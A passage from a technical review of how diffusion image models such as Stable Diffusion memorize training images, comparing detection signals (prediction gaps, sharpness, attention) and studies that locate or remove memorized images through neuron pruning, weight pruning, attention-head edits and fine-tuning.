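$$d_{\text{local}}=\frac{\frac1T\sum_t\lVert(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing))\odot m\rVert_2}{\frac1N\sum_i m_i}.$$

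The symbol $\odot$ means position-by-position multiplication, so the parts that aren't copied get less weight. Chen and colleagues kept 300 of Webster's prompts, because not all 500 are prone to memorization, and scored each image separately. Over 50 steps, the weighting raised the share of partial copies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 56.0% to 92.6%. The method caught all the full copies with or without the weighting. The map is available only at the end of a run, so this method can't stop a copy early.

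### Sharp peaks

*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) treats the model's probability distribution as a landscape. A memorized image is a narrow peak, because almost any change to it makes it much less probable. An ordinary prompt has a broad hill that covers many possible images. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the log probability, measures how sharply the landscape curves. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the second derivative of the log probability is −1, and for a standard deviation of 0.1 it is −100.

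The network's noise prediction also gives the slope of the landscape, $s_\theta=-\epsilon_\theta/b_t$, so Wen and colleagues' gap is a difference between two slopes. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same centre and aligned axes, let $k_i$ be the curvature in direction $i$ without the prompt and $k_{c,i}$ the curvature with it, both as positive numbers. The expected squared difference between the slopes is then

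$$\sum_i\frac{(k_{c,i}-k_i)^2}{k_{c,i}}.$$

If the prompt raises the curvature in one direction from 1 to 100, that direction contributes 98, while an increase from 1 to 2 contributes only 0.5.

At the first step, the noise makes all landscapes look broad. Jeon and colleagues therefore multiply the difference in slopes by the difference in Hessians and use the squared norm of the product, $\lVert H^\Delta s^\Delta\rVert^2$. This changes the exponent in the formula from 2 to 4, so the first contribution becomes about 960,000 while the second remains 0.5.

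They compared the signals on the same prompts, with four images each. "Caught" is the share of memorized prompts found at 1% false alarms.

| Signal | Steps needed | AUC, SD 1.4 | Caught, SD 1.4 | AUC, SD 2.0 | Caught, SD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | 1 | 0.992 | 94.4% | 0.980 | 87.6% |
| Prediction gap | 50 | 0.996 | 98.2% | 0.990 | 94.9% |
| Attention entropy, one layer | 1 | 0.839 | 13.0% | 0.853 | 0% |
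| Attention entropy, end of run | 50 | 0.628 | 0% | 0.820 | 0% |
| Gap weighted by bright ending | 50 | 0.997 | 98.0% | 0.990 | 94.5% |
| Gap weighted by sharpness | 1 | 0.998 | 98.2% | 0.991 | 89.5% |

Attention entropy does far worse in Jeon and colleagues' test than in Ren and colleagues' own. Ren and colleagues took all their ordinary prompts from GPT-4, while Jeon and colleagues also used photo captions and prompts from users. In the earlier test, entropy may partly have separated GPT-4's sentences from web captions. The end marker's attention is also a weaker detector by itself. In Kim and Lee's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it had an AUC of 0.886 and caught 39.0%, so much of the weighted version's accuracy must come from the prediction gap.

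### What happens in the first steps

Kim and colleagues explain why the gap is visible so early. At the first step the latent $z_T$ is almost pure noise, so without a prompt the network predicts roughly $z_T$. With a memorized prompt, the prediction also contains the training image $x_0$, with a minus sign because the network treats everything except the image as noise:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_T,T,\varnothing)\approx z_T,\qquad \epsilon_\theta(z_T,T,c)\approx z_T-\frac{a_T}{b_T}x_0.$$

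The gap is therefore proportional to the training image $x_0$. Guidance with scale $s$ multiplies the gap by $s$, so the first estimate of the clean image is $\hat x_0\approx s\,x_0$. At the usual scale of 7.5, the estimate points toward the training image but is about 7.5 times too large.

The next latent contains more of the training image, and less of the initial noise, than it should at that noise level. Runs from different seeds become more alike, and so do the network's later predictions as a result. After 10 of 50 steps, the remaining variation between seeds correlates with the final SSCD score (absolute correlation 0.71).

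The approximation is fairly rough. In memorized cases, the median cosine between the prompt's contribution and the negative of the training image was 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between the SSCD score and the excess of the training image in the latents, summed over all steps. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the sum includes the last latents, which are nearly the finished picture and will contain more of the training image if that picture is a copy.

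The evidence that guidance contributes is better. SSCD scores for the same prompts were consistently higher at a guidance scale of 7.5 than without guidance. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Jain and colleagues, who prevented copies by leaving guidance off during the early steps and turning it on later.

Kim and colleagues conclude that overfitting alone can't explain memorization, because with guidance the early error is larger for memorized images. But training doesn't use guidance, and without it the error for memorized images is smaller at every step they measured, as expected from overfitting. Overfitting and guidance are compatible explanations, since training makes the network predict a particular image from the prompt, and guidance amplifies that prediction until the seed has little effect on the output.

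The seed still has some influence. Jeon and colleagues reduced copying by adjusting the initial noise to lower the sharpness measure, without changing the prompt or the weights.

### One phenomenon or four?

The prediction gap and sharpness are closely related mathematically. Kim and Lee show that at each position, the squared difference between the slopes with and without the prompt equals the corresponding difference in curvature, when averaged over the prompts that could have produced the picture. For a single prompt, the two are only approximately equal, but the approximation improves near the end of the run.

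Attention is less closely linked to the gap between predictions made with and without a prompt. The start marker's vector is the same in both cases because no words come before it. If all attention in both passes of Stable Diffusion 1.4 went to that marker, the gap would be zero. A large gap therefore requires attention to other tokens, but such attention doesn't guarantee one, since those tokens' value vectors may have little effect on the prediction. This could explain why attention accompanies memorization but detects it less reliably.

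Template copies allow a more direct comparison, because Webster's data include masks of the regions that stay the same. Kim and Lee measured the overlap between each signal's map and these masks as intersection over union, using each method's best threshold.

| Map | SD 1.4 templates | SD 2.1 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.560 | 0.649 |
| Bright ending | 0.751 | 0.933 |
| Sharpness with the prompt | 0.586 | 0.649 |
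| Squared prediction gap | 0.830 | 0.785 |
| Sharpness with the prompt minus sharpness without it | 0.899 | 0.943 |

The maps don't fully match. Bright ending often marks detailed areas that the model didn't copy. It does well on version 2.1 partly because the uncopied areas in that version's images are mostly plain floors.

### Prompts that leave little choice

A prompt can also restrict the picture without any copying. Kim and Lee give the example of a prompt asking for a black background. The background pixels barely vary, so the landscape is sharp there even though the model hasn't memorized anything. This is why sharpness with the prompt does little better in the table than marking the whole image. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it detected only 8.2% of memorized prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. Subtracting the sharpness without the prompt raised this to 98.2%, because near the end of the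 run the network predicts that a black background will stay black even with an empty prompt.

Kim and Lee also replaced the empty-prompt prediction with one from Stable Diffusion 1.1, a less-trained version of the same model. The gap between the two predictions identified 98.8% of memorized cases. Both predictions use the same full prompt, so the prompt's specificity alone can't easily explain the result, which supports the view that the signal reflects overfitting.

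In Jeon and colleagues' test, the detector based on the ordinary prediction gap flagged 491 of 500 prompts (98.2%). If this is the list that Kim and colleagues describe, Webster's labels mark only 345 of the prompts as producing some kind of copy, so the detector must also have flagged at least 146 of the 155 labelled "none". At least one "none" label is wrong, because Kim and colleagues found that the prompt produces exact copies. But unless nearly all of them are wrong, a large gap can also occur for prompts that rarely or never produce a copy.

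## Whether a memorized image has a location in the weights

The prediction gap and the other warning signs show that a copy is likely, but not which weights produce it. Two studies from 2024 report that switching off a small part of Stable Diffusion stops it from copying particular photographs. A study from 2026 reports that the photographs remain in the model afterwards. The findings conflict partly because, as with styles, "location" can mean where the prompt's information enters, where an edit works, or where the weights store the picture.

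### A few neurons in the value layers

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons responsible for memorization in the cross-attention value layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, covering the shrinking half and the middle of the network. A neuron here is one entry of the value vectors that a layer computes from the prompt's tokens. The team chose these layers after switching off whole layers one at a time. Switching off value layers in the enlarging half barely affected copying, and switching off some attention key layers made the pictures stop matching the prompt.

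Their method, NeMo, measures copying after a single denoising step. It subtracts the initial noise from the predicted noise for ten seeds and compares the results, which look alike for a memorized prompt. The cutoff for this similarity is 0.428, one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts. The search then has two stages:

1. **Selection.** For each neuron, the program computes $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$, where $a$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on the memorized prompt, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on ordinary prompts. It switches off all neurons with $|z|$ above 5, then lowers this threshold until the similarity falls below the cutoff. It also adds the most active neurons in each layer, since a neuron that always varies a lot can matter without having a high $z$.
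2. **Refinement.** The program switches the selected neurons back on, first layer by layer and then one by one, while the others stay off. If the similarity stays low, it drops them from the list.

Hintersdorf and colleagues call a prompt verbatim if its best SSCD score is above 0.7. For these prompts, NeMo found a median of four neurons, and for 28 prompts it found only one. Switching them off lowered the median SSCD score from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. The images still matched the prompts about as well as before. Since the neurons' outputs were set to zero rather than reversed, this is good evidence that copying from the original prompt depends on them in normal use.

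For template memorization, the median was 21 neurons, and about a third of the prompts had 50 or more. These results are harder to interpret because the group contains every prompt with a score of 0.7 or less, so it probably includes most of the 155 prompts that Webster labelled as copying nothing.

A short list can also leave out neurons that take part in the copying. Suppose a copy requires neurons A and B together. Switching A back on while B is off doesn't restore the copy, so refinement drops A and lists only B. Refinement therefore finds a small set of neurons that is enough to interrupt the copying. Before refinement, the median for verbatim prompts was 26.5 neurons.

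A neuron in these layers has 768 incoming weights, far fewer than the 16,384 numbers in a picture's latent. Two neurons in the first layer also account for 17% of the verbatim prompts, one for pictures of people and the other for podcast covers, and they can hardly contain all those pictures. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out.

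*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that a network must grow with the number of training examples to reproduce them all. Memorized images must therefore take up capacity, but the proof doesn't determine where in the network they would be.

### One percent of the MLP weights

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, looked in a different place, the second layer of each MLP in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used Wanda, a method for removing unimportant weights from language models, to find important ones. A weight's score is

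$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert H_j\rVert_2,$$

where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $H_j$ lists the activations of input $j$ on a set of memorized prompts. A weight of 0.2 on an input with $\lVert H_j\rVert_2=10$ scores 2, while a weight of 0.8 on an input with $\lVert H_j\rVert_2=1$ scores only 0.8. For each output, the program takes the top 1% of weights and keeps those that score higher than they do with an empty prompt. It combines the selections from several denoising steps and permanently sets those weights to zero.

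Chavhan and colleagues did this separately for ten sets of ten prompts. The selected weights overlapped strongly, and pruning the weights found with one set also reduced copying on memorized prompts outside it. They conclude that memorized images share a small subspace of the model. The effect on other prompts is useful evidence that the pruning isn't specific to ten captions. The overlap is weaker evidence of a shared subspace, because comparing with an empty prompt may select weights that matter for any text. Repeating the selection with ordinary prompts would test this.

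They also fine-tuned the model on a dataset in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An extraction test found eight real copies before pruning and none afterwards.

### The same images from other text vectors

Both studies mainly tested images with their original captions. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), whose team included all five NeMo authors, tested whether other inputs could still produce the images. Its test, DoRI, searches for text vectors that make the model reproduce a known image. These vectors need not correspond to any words. Because the test requires the image and full access to the weights, it can check whether a known image has been removed but can't discover unknown ones.

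The table shows the percentage of verbatim images that reappeared in at least one of ten generated pictures, judged by an SSCD score above 0.7. The test on Stable Diffusion 2.0 covers only 32 images.

| Change to the model | SD 1.4, original caption | SD 1.4, other vectors | SD 2.0, original caption | SD 2.0, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | | 100 | |
| NeMo | 20 | 99 | 6 | 100 |
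| Wanda | 0 | 72 | 0 | 53 |
| ESD (concept removal) | 11 | 98 | | |
| Fine-tuning against copies | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The search itself could put the picture into the input. The text vectors together contain 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the latent, and Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a long enough search can make the model produce any image. They therefore limited the search and tested it on images that the model had not memorized. It reproduced at most 2% of them. Such images generally needed about ten times as much searching, and even pictures that the model had generated itself needed about four times as much.

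This control makes the main result convincing for exact copies, although it used the unpruned model. The search gave similar results when it started from random vectors instead of the original caption, so the caption was not supplying the missing information.

The evidence is weaker for template copies. When Kowalczuk and colleagues scored the foreground separately, the search recovered 35% of the images after NeMo. The unmodified model had copied only 14% with the original prompts, and the search reproduced 7% of images that were not memorized. The search itself may therefore have produced some of the recovered foregrounds.

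### Scattered vectors, activations and weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization is not local, and give three further findings in support.

All 100 searches for one memorized image succeeded from random starting points, and the resulting text vectors were still spread widely across the space. Many inputs therefore lead to the image, but they may do so in related ways. Adding one fixed vector to 100 random points leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the points can be far apart and still share the component that triggers the copy. The distances grew during these searches, so the changes were not all identical, but they could still have a part in common.

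With the initial noise fixed, the 100 text vectors for one image produced activations that differed from each other about as much as those produced by 100 prompts for different memorized images. This is almost unavoidable in the value layers, because their activations are the text vectors multiplied by a matrix. A distance computed over all neurons can also hide similarities in a few of them.

NeMo and Wanda each selected different weights for different vectors, even when the image was the same. For Wanda, the overlap (intersection over union) was below 0.6 in most layers. The overlap was no higher between vectors for the same image than between vectors for different memorized images, which is evidence against each image having its own weights. An overlap of 0.6 would still suggest a shared set, since two random sets that each contain 1% of the weights would overlap by only about 0.005. The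 results are therefore compatible with Chavhan and colleagues' claim that memorized images share some weights.

Stronger pruning tests the claim more directly. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo five times, each time removing the neurons that it linked to the newly found vectors. A further search still recovered 99% of the images. With Wanda, they increased the share of pruned weights:

| Weights pruned | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
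|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images recovered | 73% | 54% | 32% | 17% | 8% | 1% |
| FID | 16.9 | 18.2 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 37.3 |

Pruning 10% of the weights removed nearly all the copies but also damaged ordinary pictures. The steady decline in copies would be expected if the memorized images were spread over many weights that the model also uses for other things. General damage to the model could also cause this decline, and pruning the same number of random weights would show how much of it such damage explains.

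### Removing the image by fine-tuning

Kowalczuk and colleagues then trained all the model's weights. They paired the vectors that make the model reproduce a memorized image with new pictures of similar content, so that it would learn to draw something related instead of a copy. They also included ordinary captioned images. After five passes through the memorized images, the search recovered only 2% of them, and FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6.

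They take this as support for changing the whole model. But the training used the same kind of search as the test, so the model may have learned to resist that search without losing the picture. This is less likely given that the recovery rate reached only 3% after further fine-tuning on other images. The experiment also doesn't show that every part of the model had to change. Fine-tuning with LoRA failed, but LoRA limits how complex the change to each weight matrix can be, so its failure doesn't show where the changes have to be made. Training only the MLP layers, or only the convolutional ones, would be more informative.

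### Twelve heads in the early layers

Lian and colleagues make the newest claim for a location: memorization depends mainly on a few attention heads in the first four cross-attention layers. Their semantic-control score compares a head's attention maps with the prompt, $A^c$, and without it, $A^u$:

$$S=1-\frac{\langle A^c,A^u\rangle}{\lVert A^c\rVert_2\,\lVert A^u\rVert_2}.$$

Suppose that without a prompt, an image position gives 0.90 of its attention to the start marker and 0.05 to each of two other tokens. If a memorized prompt changes this attention to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, the score at that position is 0.50. If an ordinary prompt changes it to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the score is 0.002. A few heads in the early layers had unusually high scores on memorized prompts, but in deeper layers, memorized and ordinary prompts looked similar.

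Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads in each cross-attention layer. Switching off the three highest-scoring heads in each of the first four layers lowered the average SSCD score from 0.51 to 0.16. Switching off the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect, and switching off three random heads had a moderate effect. Three random heads include about one of the top three on average, so a moderate effect is expected. This comparison is good evidence that the score identifies heads that matter for copying.

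For their final method, Lian and colleagues remove only part of each head's output. If $H^c$ and $H^u$ are the outputs with and without the prompt and $R=H^c-H^u$, the new output is

$$\tilde H^c=H^c-\lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c,R\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R.$$

With $\lambda=1$, this prevents copying as effectively as switching off the heads, and the pictures match their prompts slightly better. The table gives the results for different groups of layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

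| Cross-attention layers changed | SSCD score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| 13 to 16 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
| 5 to 16 | 0.218 | 0.193 |
| All | 0.069 | 0.174 |

The early layers are the best place to intervene. Changing the other twelve layers together also prevents most copying, but the CLIP score drops so far that many pictures have probably stopped following the prompt, and an unrelated picture would have a low SSCD score anyway. For ordinary prompts, the CLIP score was 0.339 both with and without the change to the early heads, so the method doesn't simply weaken every prompt.

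Other results suggest that the selected heads account for most of the copying but not all of it. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) selects heads by how sharply they attend to a trigger token. For exact copies, weakening only some heads lowered the SSCD similarity score to about 0.3 at best, while weakening all of them lowered it to about 0.1. The number of heads weakened mattered much less for template copies.

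In the first four layers, the heads that Lian and colleagues selected also contain 77% of the neurons that NeMo identified, compared with 37.5% for three heads chosen at random. The two methods therefore pick out much the same part of the network. This overlap isn't independent evidence that memorized images are stored there, because both methods look for an unusual response to the original caption in cross-attention.

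Lian and colleagues report tests only with the memorized images' own captions, including on a model fine-tuned on 2,500 captioned photographs. Their method might handle other text vectors better than NeMo does, since it selects heads anew for each input, but those vectors could also trigger a copy through heads whose scores don't stand out. The method changes no weights, so it doesn't remove the image from the model.

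The evidence for newer designs is limited. In Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 of the 500 prompts gave an SSCD score above 0.3. The method lowered their average score from 0.34 to 0.22, but 0.34 is already far below the usual threshold for a copy.

### A local route to a spread-out picture

Most of these results are consistent with each other if the link from the caption to the image is localized in the weights but the image itself is stored across many of them.

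| Result | If the selected weights store the picture | If they are only part of a route to it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a few neurons or heads stops copying from the caption | Expected | Expected |
| Two neurons account for 17% of the verbatim prompts | Unlikely | Expected |
| Other text vectors bring the image back after pruning | Unlikely | Expected |
| Five rounds of NeMo don't prevent this | Unlikely | Expected if there are many possible routes |
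| More pruning of MLP weights makes fewer images return | Expected | Expected if the storage includes these layers |

Lian and colleagues also explain their result in terms of a route through the model. They suggest that the early layers are a bottleneck through which the text sets the subject and layout, while deeper layers refine the picture. Their disagreement with Kowalczuk and colleagues is therefore smaller than it appears from the titles, because the early heads and neurons can be necessary for copying a photograph from its caption even though the model can produce the same photograph without them.

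The evidence for spread-out storage is less direct than the evidence for a local route. DoRI shows that the weights NeMo and Wanda selected were not the only ones holding the image, but it doesn't exclude a small store elsewhere that many text vectors can reach. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off a random half of the neurons in individual convolutional layers of the shrinking half, and the model still produced the copies. This doesn't rule out a store in the enlarging half, or one redundant enough to survive the loss.

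Researchers could settle this question with two versions of one model, saved before and after it memorizes a set of repeated photographs. Chavhan and colleagues already produced such a pair by fine-tuning. Researchers would restore one group of weights at a time to its earlier values, then test whether the model still reproduces each photograph from its caption or from other text vectors found by a limited search. Running the same search on the earlier model would show how often it succeeds when the photograph was never memorized.

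If restoring a group of weights to its earlier values stopped the model from copying the photograph when given the caption, but not when given other vectors, that group would belong to the route from the caption to the photograph. If restoring one small group made the photograph as hard to recover as it was in the earlier model, and restoring random groups of the same size did not, the photograph would have a location in the weights. If the photograph became gradually harder to recover as more groups were restored, its storage would be spread out. The answer might differ for images memorized during the original training, which the model learned together with millions of others.
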